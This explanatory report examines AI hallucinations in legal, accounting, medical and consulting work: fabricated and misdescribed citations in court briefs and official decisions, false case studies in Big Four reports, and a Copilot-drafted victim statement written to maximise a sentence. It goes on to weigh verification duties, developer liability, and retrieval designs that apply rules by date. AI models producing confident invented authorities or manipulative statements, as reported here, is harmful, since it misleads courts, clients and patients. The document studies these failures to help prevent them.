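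The number of cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". In February, Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse.

Part of the fall may be due to delays in finding decisions. If the quarterly figures cover every decision made in 2026, the other 944 in the database date from earlier years, which is over 200 more than it held at the end of 2025. Charlotin apparently found those extra decisions later, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too. The database also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI without a problem or how many false citations went unnoticed.

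Counts for Britain are smaller and use different definitions. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October.

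### Real cases with invented quotations

In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a lower court had penalised a Texas lawyer for suing two companies without properly investigating the client's claims. A colleague at the same firm signed a brief appealing the penalty. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in the brief. Fifteen of the quotations were attributed to real court decisions and one to an opponent's brief.

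One of the misstatements was that an earlier decision had reversed a penalty that it had actually upheld. The lawyer told the court that the errors came from publicly available versions of the cases. The judges searched the free databases the lawyer had named and found none of the quotations. They concluded that the lawyer had used AI to write most or all of the brief and had not checked it. They imposed a $2,500 sanction in February 2026. The firm had already won the appeal that the false quotations were meant to support, because the judges had overturned the original penalty in January.

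In the Ninth Circuit case *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a California immigration firm represented a family seeking asylum. Its opening brief cited two nonexistent cases and attributed quotations to two real ones that did not contain them. An employee who was not yet licensed had written the legal arguments, probably with AI, although the firm said it banned AI. The lawyer who signed the brief had not read the cases. The government's lawyers did not point out the errors.

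A second lawyer at the firm noticed the nonexistent cases while preparing for the hearing. The firm told the court they were typing errors and replaced them with real cases that had similar names but did not support the argument. At the hearing, the second lawyer denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible.

The family won its case in November 2025. In June 2026 the court fined both lawyers $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months, as the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports. The judges wrote that an earlier admission and apology might have led to a lighter penalty, so the size of a sanction is a poor measure of how bad the original AI error was.

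The Ninth Circuit warned in an order that inaccurate descriptions of real cases may be more dangerous than invented cases, because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them. The order itself appears to misdescribe a real source, swapping the error rates of Westlaw and Lexis when it cites the study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. The study exists and contains both numbers, so a quick check would not reveal the mistake.

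Removing a false citation does not always correct the error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Markus Brinsa, describes a lawyer who learned that some quotations in a filing did not exist. The lawyer deleted the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had to pay $2,500 personally. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted fake cases but left the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support. According to Vaquill, the court called this a coverup, and the resulting penalties and fees exceeded $110,000.

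Lawyers can't rely on opposing counsel to catch invented citations, because opposing counsel may use the same kind of tool and check just as little. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's fees in Mississippi, both sides filed briefs with invented citations. The law firm Steptoe reports that in June 2026 the judge removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from that federal district for two years.

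### Prosecutors, judges and an arbitrator

False citations can do more damage when the person relying on them has official power. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue prosecuting a child for something he allegedly did when he was 11. The written decision referred three times to a case that does not exist, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). The child's lawyers discovered the false citations after receiving the decision in October. The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome.

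The Guardian understood that the false case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have deliberately used an AI tool, and a policy that covered only chatbots would not have helped.

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had made such an error before, as Rose (2026) notes in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*. In an earlier extradition appeal, the CPS cited two nonexistent authorities. A junior barrister then repeated both in another document, according to the Law Gazette. The errors came to light before the hearing, and the judge accepted an apology. A citation looks better established each time someone copies it, even if nobody has opened the source.

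Charlotin's database also includes decisions by arbitrators and judges, who are supposed to evaluate such material. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent authorities. In May, in *Payne v. The State*, the Supreme Court of Georgia cancelled a trial court's order in a criminal case and sent the case back. The database attributes the false citations in that case to both a prosecutor and a judge. The Supreme Court suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

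Bot Mutiny also describes a failure in court that did not involve a citation. An English police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked it for a statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The statement was supposed to be the mother's own account. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare such a statement this way, but left the offender's four-year sentence in place. The Guardian reported that the police force had removed the officer from frontline duty.

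### Advisory papers by large firms

The large accounting and consulting firms have had similar problems, but mostly in papers that give advice or advertise their services. The Australian government paid Deloitte Australia about AU$440,000 (US$290,000) for a 2025 review of a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited academic works that did not exist. The report also attributed a made-up quotation to a federal judge.

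Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed, probably to reassure readers, but this also raises the question of how much the recommendations depended on the evidence cited for them.

KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in 2026. The report made false claims about how four organisations used AI, according to *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed* (Umesh, 2026). For example, it said that UBS, a Swiss bank, used AI agents to give investment advice and monitor compliance, which UBS told the Financial Times was "factually incorrect". The company GPTZero found the errors, and the newspaper verified them.

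Umesh (2026) reports in *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors* that GPTZero also found fabricated and misattributed citations in papers from PwC's Middle East business. The papers were about AI, public services and electric vehicles, and PwC's partners used them to win clients. EY, another Big Four accounting firm, had withdrawn a report too. Cawley (2026) reports in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* that the consulting firm was accused in November 2026 of publishing a research paper with as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

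GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text and benefits from the publicity, which is some reason to be cautious about its claim that AI caused the errors. The errors themselves are better established, at least in KPMG's case, because organisations named in the report said its descriptions were wrong.

These incidents show that a large firm's review process can miss false sources. None shows that a firm misapplied an accounting standard. An invented case study in a marketing paper is a serious failure, but it is different from recording development costs under the wrong country's rule. The incidents are weak evidence about audits, which follow different procedures and have legal consequences if they go wrong. *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* (Germer, 2026) nonetheless argues that recent failures at large firms strengthen concerns about AI in auditing.

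### Wrong treatments, valuations, instructions and codes

There is very little public evidence of AI errors in the regulated work itself. There is no well-known case in which a language model's wrong choice of treatment led a company to restate its accounts or an actuary to correct a pension valuation. There is also no well-known, confirmed case in which a language model's wrong billing code led to a penalty.

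Medicine has a few examples, including one that Fortune magazine reported in 2025. A patient in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health, had added a false diagnosis when it summarised his records. According to his medical practice, a member of staff noticed the mistake but accidentally saved the uncorrected version.

A better-known case involved no professional. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), three doctors in Washington State, described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic, and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not confirm exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

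Such errors may stay hidden partly because records are missing, and partly because most professional work has no opponent who wants to find a mistake. If a model applied the American rule on development costs to the IFRS company that spent 10 million on a new machine, the company's profit would be 6 million too low, but its published accounts would look ordinary. An outsider would need the company's internal documents to learn when the project met the six conditions for recording an asset.

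An auditor who caught the mistake would normally ask the company to correct it before publication, so there would be no public trace. If the company had to restate its accounts later, it would disclose the error and its size but would not have to say that a chatbot had suggested the treatment. An actuary's unusual discount rate may look like a matter of judgement. Medicare's payment reviews distinguish incorrect codes from missing documents, but they do not record whether AI chose the code.

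Models often got AusClinBench's billing questions wrong from memory, so they have probably caused some billing errors in practice. The scores don't measure how often this happens, because many clinics use billing software that consults the current schedule, and staff correct some mistakes. The lack of confirmed cases is equally poor evidence that the models' billing work is accurate.

### What executives report

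Surveys can cover errors that never become public. In August 2026, 26% of executives said that internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or an outside audience (Gaetano, 2026, *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*). Some executives may not have known about errors, and others may have been reluctant to admit them.

The phrase "the board or an outside audience" also combines different outcomes. If a director notices a wrong number before publication, the company's controls have worked, at least partly. The share of executives whose companies had published an error could therefore be much lower than 26%. *1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors Have Reached External* (O'Bannon, 2026) appears to describe the same survey, but its headline omits the board. The sponsor's identity matters too, because a company that sells audit software or advice would gain from an alarming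 result.

IBM, which sells software for overseeing AI, commissioned another survey in September 2026. Censuswide, a polling company, questioned 3,221 executives at large organisations in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). Of those executives, 40% said their organisation had changed its AI policy in response. An "incident" need not be a wrong answer, so the difference between the two surveys does not show that the error rate tripled in a month. Neither survey shows how often AI misapplies a professional standard.

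### What each profession has to check

In American courts, the person who signs a filing is responsible for checking it. The Ninth Circuit stressed that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a false document, and that it was not punishing anyone for using AI. It made no difference who had drafted the brief or whether the firm banned AI. The court quoted a California decision that requires a lawyer to have "personally read and verified" every citation in a filing.

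In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association takes a more flexible approach. It lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, and tells managers to set clear policies. The opinion is advisory, but courts and state bars enforce binding duties. *AI Hallucinations Put Three California Lawyers In State Bar Crosshairs* (California Courts Newsroom, April 2026) reported that two lawyers faced disciplinary charges over false citations and that a third had accepted a short suspension.

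Courts disagree about whether they need special rules for AI. The Fifth Circuit considered making everyone who files a document certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It abandoned the proposal because existing rules already required accuracy. But according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), one American state now requires people filing documents to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". That wording covers misdescribed cases as well as invented ones.

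In England, the High Court has extended responsibility to managers. In *Ayinde*, a 2025 case about fictitious citations, it said that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties (New Law Journal, 2025). Possible sanctions include paying the other side's costs, losing the case and referral to a regulator.

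Accountants have a more general duty to decide whether a tool's output is suitable before using it. This duty comes from their international ethics code, which added rules on technology in December 2024. For audits of American listed companies, the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board make one partner responsible for the whole audit. Auditors must also document their work so that an experienced auditor from outside the team could understand it. Meeting that requirement would be difficult if they relied on a chatbot's answer that didn't cite the governing provision.

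Under ASOP No. 56, the American actuarial standard on modelling, an actuary who relies on someone else's model should try to understand its purpose, general operation and main limitations, and should disclose the reliance. This works well for a spreadsheet that projects pension payments. But an actuary can understand a language model only in very general terms, which is not enough to tell whether it has reproduced a particular rule correctly.

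Medical regulators put more emphasis on judgement. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible when they use AI and should be ready to explain why they followed or rejected its suggestion. Ahpra, the Australian regulator, tells health practitioners to apply their own judgement to AI output and to check any records AI writes for them.

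Judgement is a good way to catch some errors, such as a false diagnosis of diabetes in a patient the doctor knows. But it can't show that a billing code changed last month or that the maximum penalty for an advertisement is $60,000. The professional has to read the rule in force to check a codified answer. The California requirement to read every citation suits these questions better than a general instruction to be careful, although it takes more time.

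### Should the developer share the liability?

The rules above determine whether professionals face discipline, but not who should ultimately pay for the harm. A court could suspend a lawyer for failing to check a citation, and the lawyer could still have a good claim against the company that sold the research tool.

The main argument for leaving liability with the professional is that they know the case and can look up the rule. A developer usually can't know whether a question concerns a company's 2026 or 2027 accounts. Clients also benefit from having one person who must answer for the work. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that when the CPS apologised for its false citations in the extradition appeal, it accepted that "the operative cause was human error" in failing to verify them. If developers paid for every such error, professionals would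 have less reason to check.

On the other hand, a developer can prevent the same error for thousands of users at once. Charlotin attributes the fall in court cases to better models and tools, which supports this because developers build them. Developers can also measure how often their products fail, while an individual accountant sees only a few answers.

Developers and professionals both need a reason to take care. Suppose a tool answers 100,000 questions a year and gets 1% of them wrong. Professionals catch 90% of the 1,000 errors, and each of the remaining 100 costs a client $5,000, for a total of $500,000. If the developer spent $300,000 to reduce the error rate to 0.2%, only 20 errors would get through, costing clients $100,000. The improvement would prevent $400,000 in losses, more than the developer spent on it. But if professionals had to pay for all the losses, the developer would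 benefit only if customers could see that the tool had improved and would pay more for it.

Customers may find that hard to see if sellers define errors narrowly. Some sellers of legal tools appear to count only nonexistent sources as hallucinations. The Ninth Circuit agreed with Magesh and colleagues that this is "plainly irrational", because a tool that linked to the same real case in every answer would count as free of hallucinations. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), where a lawyer had used a product from the established publisher Westlaw, the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains with such tools.

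Professional liability also doesn't protect people who have no professional. In Vaquill's analysis, 59% of the American entries involved people representing themselves. These people often use AI because they can't afford a lawyer, and they may not know how to check a citation, but courts can still reject their filings or fine them.

A practical difficulty with suing developers is proof. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 466 do not identify the tool. Even if the user saved the conversation, the developer could argue that the user left out an important fact or ignored a warning. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled in 2025 against a radio host who sued because ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. That was a defamation case, so it does not decide whether a professional could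 recover losses from the developer of a tool sold for legal research.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier by treating software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses. A patient injured by a wrong dose from a defective AI tool might therefore have a claim against the tool's maker. An investor who lost money because of a wrong figure in a GIPS report would have to rely on other laws.

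Authorities can also hold developers to what they promise. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records. The attorney general alleged that the company had made misleading claims about how rarely the software hallucinated. The settlement required clearer disclosures but no payment, and the company denied wrongdoing.

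The case for keeping professionals responsible for what they sign is strong, because they can read the governing provision and the developer can't do it for them. The case for also holding the developer liable is strongest where a reasonable check would not have revealed the error. For example, if a research tool labelled a repealed rule as current, an accountant could read the rule carefully, apply it correctly and still be wrong.

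## Building a system that looks up and applies the standard

Developers determine much of a research tool's reliability on codified questions before anyone uses it, when they choose which texts to store and how to label them. If the tool labels a repealed rule as current, an accountant can't easily spot the error, but the developer can because the label comes from the developer's own database.

### The answering procedure

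A system can answer a codified question in eight steps:

1. Ask whether a standards body could have ruled differently without making a mistake. If it could, look for its rule before answering.
2. Establish the date, the country and the type of company or patient. If the user has left out one that affects the answer, ask for it or state an assumption.
3. Retrieve the governing provision with its scope, definitions and exceptions, and any transitional rule or official interpretation.
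4. Apply the provision to the facts, using code for the arithmetic.
5. Cite the paragraph and the edition.
6. Give the documented rationale, or report that the search found none.
7. Point out each step that depends on judgement.
8. If the governing provision is missing, decline to give a ruling and name a person or source that could settle the question.

The system gives the rationale after the answer so that the rationale can't influence the answer. A model that starts from the rationale may extend it to a case the rule treats differently, as with the cash fund.

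### A warehouse program

Suppose a private American company that reports under US GAAP spends $900,000 in 2026 on a program to run its own warehouses. Its accounting year is the calendar year. By the end of March it has spent $200,000 comparing designs. On 1 April management commits the money, and programming costs $600,000 over the rest of the year. The other $100,000 pays for staff training. The program uses a new method of steering robots that remains unproven until the end of September, by which time the company has spent $450,000 of the programming money. How much of the $900,000 should it record as an asset?

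The FASB could have required companies to capitalize all of the cost or none of it, so the answer depends on what its Codification says. A search might return paragraph 730-10-25-1, on research and development, and Subtopic 350-40, on software that a company develops for its own use. The scope paragraphs point to Subtopic 350-40 because the company doesn't plan to sell the program.

Using the date to choose the right version of the subtopic is harder, because the FASB's *Targeted Improvements to the Accounting for Internal-Use Software* (2025) amends it. Deloitte explains that the older text requires companies to start recording an asset once the "preliminary project stage" is complete, and that the amendment removes all project stages. According to EY (2025), the amendment applies to years beginning after 15 December 2027, but companies may adopt it early. This company must therefore use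 the new text from January 2028 and could already be using it.

Under the older text, the company can record programming costs as an asset once the preliminary stage is over, management has committed the money and the project will probably be completed. It would record $600,000 if management had good reason on 1 April to expect completion. Under the new text, completion doesn't count as probable while a novel feature leaves significant uncertainty about the project. The company would record only the $150,000 it spent after September, and its 2026 profit would be $450,000 lower.

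A poor answer might read:

> None of it. Paragraph 730-10-25-1 requires companies to expense research and development costs, because technology goes out of date so quickly.

The paragraph is real and does contain that requirement, so a check for fabricated citations would find nothing wrong. But the answer uses a rule from outside its scope, invents a rationale and ignores the date. A better answer would be:

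> You can capitalize $600,000 if you haven't adopted the FASB's 2025 amendments early and had good reason on 1 April to expect the project to be completed. This follows from paragraph 350-40-25-12, in the version before those amendments. The design comparison and training are expenses. If you adopted the amendments from January 2026, the figure is probably $150,000, because the robot method was unproven until the end of September. The FASB removed the project stages because companies don't always develop software in a fixed order. I found no published reason for the older rule. Your accountant should confirm whether completion was probable on 1 April, which is a judgement.

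The Codification shows pending amendments, with their dates, next to the current text. A search program that splits the page into short passages can separate an amendment from its date and return the amendment as the rule in force.

### Retrieval by edition and date

Many search programs convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and return the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. This works badly with several editions of the same rule, because two versions of a paragraph may differ by only one figure and so have almost identical lists. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) explains that similarity alone also can't show whether a provision was valid on a given date or which larger part of the law determines its scope.

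To apply the right version of a standard, a system should store every version with its dates and choose between them by date. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tested this with 32,436 versions of articles from French tax law. The article on tax-exempt income alone has had 94 versions. France's standard corporate tax rate fell in steps from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022, so a company with €300,000 of profit taxed at that rate owed €100,000 in 2018 and €75,000 in 2022.

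The program first searched by meaning and keyword for the five most relevant articles. It then selected the version of each article that was valid on the date in the question. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered 209 questions about past rules.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No text | 3.0% |
| The right article in its current version | 2.7% |
| Five articles found by search, in the versions for the date | 98.3% |
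| The right article in the right version | 99.1% |

The first two scores are low partly because Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions that every model had failed from memory in four attempts, and because in all but one case the current text did not contain the answer. The scores therefore don't measure how often an ordinary legal tool goes wrong. The 98.3% is more informative, though 175 of the questions gave the article number, which made the search easier. Each question referred to a single date. The researchers did not test comparisons between two versions, or whether a system would wrongly return a future rule, as it might with IFRS 18.

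The software can be fairly simple. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) built an elaborate map of how documents and their versions relate, and tested it on software manuals and five amended British statutes. Organising the search by version raised accuracy by 21 to 47 points. But in one comparison, a plain filter on version labels scored 85.5% and the map 86.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The map was more useful when the researchers added a record of what changed between versions. Answering a question such as "When did this duty begin?" may require comparing two editions.

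A dated database helps only if the system uses the dates. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) found that ordinary legal search agents rarely limited their searches by date, while an agent trained for the purpose did so consistently. A developer could avoid relying on the model for this by requiring a date for every search.

A court or an interpretations committee can change what a provision means without changing its wording. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that a system should either rely on an authoritative decision or flag the need for legal interpretation, rather than silently infer such a change. Some relevant facts will never be in a public database of rules. In the warehouse example, only the company knows whether it adopted the amendments early.

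### Checking that the source supports the answer

After the model drafts an answer, a program can confirm that the cited paragraph exists in the right edition and contains any words the answer quotes. In Verma's test of legal citations, this text search would have caught most of the quotations that GPT-5 wrongly accepted when they came from a page other than the one cited. If the answer paraphrases the rule, a model or a person has to judge whether the paragraph supports the paraphrase.

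A system should run the simple check first. Kim and colleagues tested this on academic references, checking whether each reference was genuine and accurate but not whether it supported a claim. GPT-5.1 with access to databases caught 96.7% of the false references but also flagged 47.8% of the valid ones. When a rule-based program checked every reference first and passed only uncertain cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two together caught 99.0% of the false references and flagged 3.7% of the valid ones. Kim and colleagues treat the second result as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the test.

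Suppose 20 of 1,000 citations are false. At these rates, GPT-5.1 would flag about 487 citations, of which 468 would be valid. The two-stage check would flag about 56, of which 36 would be valid. A reviewer could check 56 citations carefully, but would probably start skimming long before finishing 487.

A support check can't detect that the system failed to retrieve a provision. An answer that cites GIPS provision 1.A.35 correctly will pass even if the system missed 2.A.12. An outdated answer will also pass if the checker compares it with the same outdated edition.

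### Rules as computer programs

A language model may apply the same paragraph of a standard differently on two occasions, whereas a conventional program gives the same result each time. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (August 2026), Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to turn NICE guidelines on diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer into logical rules. One rule is to offer a pancreatic CT scan if a patient has pancreatic abnormalities and does not have jaundice.

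The model first listed the medical terms in the guideline, then defined relations such as "have" and "offer", and then wrote the rules. The researchers gave it six worked examples from the pancreatic guidelines and used the same examples for lung cancer. To advise on a patient, the model extracts facts from a written description, and a conventional program applies the rules to them. A doctor can trace each recommendation back to the rule and facts that produced it.

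Three clinicians independently compared the 40 pancreatic rules and 56 lung rules with NICE's text. On average, they rated 54.8% of the lung rules correct. A simpler method that wrote the rules in one step scored 58.2%, not a significant difference. The pancreatic rules did better, perhaps because the examples came from the same guidelines.

The model's most common error was leaving out a detail, such as the word "urgent". It also had trouble representing the order of steps, and consistently missed the instruction to offer a scan *before* draining the bile duct. Sometimes it produced no rule at all, especially when the advice was addressed to the health service rather than to a doctor with a patient. It rarely invented content, but in one case it specified a pancreatic CT scan where NICE had recommended only a CT scan.

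People make such mistakes too. NICE advises considering an urgent scan for people "aged 60 and over" with weight loss and certain other symptoms, but the example in the researchers' prompt covers only people older than 60. Claude's rule, which the paper also prints, correctly includes 60-year-olds. The researchers' example also requires the weight loss to be unexplained, which the recommendation they were translating does not.

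Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists. On average, 89.4% of the program's recommendations were correct, and it found 76.6% of those that applied. One recommendation applied to all 20 patients, and the program found it every time. The other recommendations applied 57 times in total, and the program found 39 of those, or 68%. It missed recommendation 1.1.5, on further tests when a CT scan leaves the diagnosis unclear, in all seven patients who needed it, a failure that the average scores don't show.

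The researchers attribute most of these errors to the facts the model extracted and think the rules were usually sound. The 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the rest have not been tested on patients. The program also treats anything missing from a record as false. If nobody recorded whether a patient had jaundice, it may apply a rule meant for patients without it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the system is not ready for clinical use.

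Code is better suited to rules that need few facts and little judgement, such as those for counting a court deadline. It can also compute a return or a discounted pension payment. But no program can apply the FASB's test of "significant uncertainty" until someone has judged how uncertain the project is.

### Referring a question to a person

A system can pass a question to a professional when it finds no governing provision, when two provisions conflict, when a support check fails, or when two attempts give different answers. Developers should build in these triggers rather than rely only on the model to decide, because models in AusClinBench usually gave a directive even when the guideline had none.

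The right threshold for referring a question to a professional depends on the cost of an error. If a referral costs $50 and a wrong answer would cost $5,000, a referral is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 1%. If a wrong answer would cost only $200, the threshold is 25%. GPT-6 Astra Pro's rate of confident errors on AusClinBench when answering from memory was 6.6%, which would be far too high if an error cost $5,000 but acceptable if it cost $200.

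This calculation assumes that the system can estimate its chance of error and that the professional will catch the mistake, but neither is certain. A reviewer who sees only the model's answer may just approve it, so a referral should include the provision, the facts used and the reason for doubt.

### What standards bodies allow

All these methods need the text of the standards, and many standards bodies restrict its use with AI. The IFRS Foundation lets people use its standards for free to prepare a company's reports or advise on them, but it requires a licence for ingesting the text "into any AI model, system or architecture", even for internal use. Read literally, this requirement could apply to an accountant who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot. Licensees automatically receive updates in a form they can build into their own software.

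Permission to read a standard doesn't always include permission to store it. The IFRS Foundation's *Terms and Conditions* prohibit automated collection from its websites. Subscribers may make up to five copies of a standard for internal use, and up to ten copies of extracts, each no longer than a quarter of the standard. The FRC's *Terms of use for users of Financial Reporting Standards* let British accountants use the standards in their professional work but require a separate licence for any other purpose.

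NICE offers a free licence for most uses of its guidance in the United Kingdom, but the licence excludes AI. An AI developer needs NICE's written permission and a signed licence, and pays a fee for international use. Users of the free licence may not change the wording or structure of a recommendation. If NICE attached the same condition to an AI licence, a system would have to quote each recommendation exactly and keep its explanation separate. Translating guidelines into logical rules could then require special permission.

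Some terms are stricter. In its *Terms & Conditions*, AICPA & CIMA objects to anyone using its website's content to train AI or including it in a language model's knowledge base. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, has built its own research tool. Under its *End User License Agreement*, NCCN bars users from entering its American cancer guidelines into an AI system without a written agreement. The ASCO Post's *NCCN Guidelines to Be Integrated Into OpenEvidence Medical AI Platform* describes one such agreement, with a company that makes an AI tool for clinicians.

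The accounting firm BDO (2025) distributes documents containing FASB material under licence and allows readers to use them only for reference. Under its terms, anyone who puts the documents into an AI tool is responsible for verifying the results. CFA Institute lets teachers put GIPS material on a password-protected site for enrolled students but not on an open one.

A website's terms don't always determine what the law permits. NICE acknowledges that its licence doesn't affect fair dealing and other copyright exceptions. In 2023 a US appeals court held that a non-profit group could post technical standards that governments had made part of the law. The case concerned free public access, so it doesn't settle whether a company may sell an AI tool built on such standards.

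A developer without a licence could store only paragraph numbers, titles and effective dates, with links to the official text. The system could show users where to look and warn them that a rule has changed. It couldn't check whether the provision supports an answer unless the user supplied the text and was entitled to do so.

### Tools built on one standard

ChatGIPS shows how easily someone can build a tool for a single standard. Grygo (2025) reports that Matthew McMaster, a managing director at the investment firm RockCreek, built it independently of his employer and CFA Institute. He uploaded the GIPS handbook and an extract from the institute's questions and answers to OpenAI's custom chatbot service, and added instructions. A performance analyst who had tried it several times found the answers helpful and said they sometimes cited specific sections.

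That account comes from one satisfied user, and Grygo reports no test of the tool's accuracy. The tool had been used in fewer than 50 conversations, and McMaster had not set a schedule for updates. CFA Institute (2026) has since reminded firms that a guidance statement covering clients who get both strategic advice and investment management from the same firm took effect on 31 December 2025. Provision 1.A.4 makes such statements binding, but a chatbot with only the handbook and an older set of answers would not include this one. CFA Institute told Grygo that it had developed an AI tool for GIPS but used it only internally.

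The AICPA's tool, Josi, draws only on the institute's library of more than 40,000 items. Inside Public Accounting's *AICPA Launches GenAI Research Tool ‘Josi’ for Accounting and Auditing Professionals* (2025) repeats the claim that this makes its answers more accurate, but gives no score to support it. Restricting the tool to this library should reduce errors from forum posts and foreign rules, but not mistakes in finding or applying the right standard.

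A buyer could test such a tool with questions about superseded rules, exceptions and gaps in the standard. A small test would prove little, because a tool that answered all of 50 test questions correctly could still have a true error rate of about 6%.

### What AI developers ask of their models

AI developers' published policies on behaviour cover uncertainty in more detail than they cover professional standards. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, a model whose answer is probably wrong should decline to give it. OpenAI also told its models to provide information on legal, medical and financial topics without giving regulated advice, and to keep disclaimers short.

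Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to match its confidence to the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with official bodies. This works well for a question like "Is 7% a sensible discount rate for this pension?", but when the question is "What must the city report?", the official body's text is the evidence. Anthropic also asks Claude to act as a conscientious professional would, which includes following relevant standards and recognising the limits of its expertise. A model that applied both instructions carefully would report the rule and give any criticism of it separately.

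Anthropic advises Claude to trust a well-established tool more than an unreliable website. That would help a model reject a forum post, but it might not help it reject a superseded regulation from a government's own database. Neither company's document gives a separate procedure for questions that a standards body has settled.

Anthropic also takes a franker tone on professional advice than OpenAI. It wants Claude to avoid the defensive caution of someone worried about liability, while OpenAI more cautiously distinguishes information from regulated advice. Their rules for customers are more alike. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibits tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic requires businesses that offer consumers legal, medical or financial advice through Claude to have a qualified professional review it. Google's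 2024 policy bars automated decisions in such fields without human supervision if they could seriously harm people.

### Short answers, full answers and refusals

A short answer with a citation is easier to check and contains fewer claims that could be wrong. If each claim has a 97% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with six claims has only an 83% chance of being entirely right. If someone asks "May we annualise this quarter's return?", the answer "No, provision 2.A.12 prohibits it" is enough for most people.

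A longer explanation is worth the risk when the answer depends on something the user didn't mention. In the warehouse example, "$600,000, under paragraph 350-40-25-12" would be short and well cited, but wrong for a company that had adopted the amendments early. The system should state this condition in the first sentence, where a busy reader will see it. It can then add background and the documented rationale for readers who want to learn the rule, or provide them only when asked.

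A refusal is safer than a confident error but often less useful than a qualified answer. Suppose someone asks a GIPS chatbot how to report on a client covered by the new guidance statement, and the chatbot has only the handbook. It could give the handbook's general requirements, name the missing statement and decline to say whether the report complies. Telling the user to consult a professional would also be right, but it wouldn't tell them which document to open. To name the statement, the chatbot needs an up-to-date list of CFA Institute's publications, even if it has no licence to store their text.
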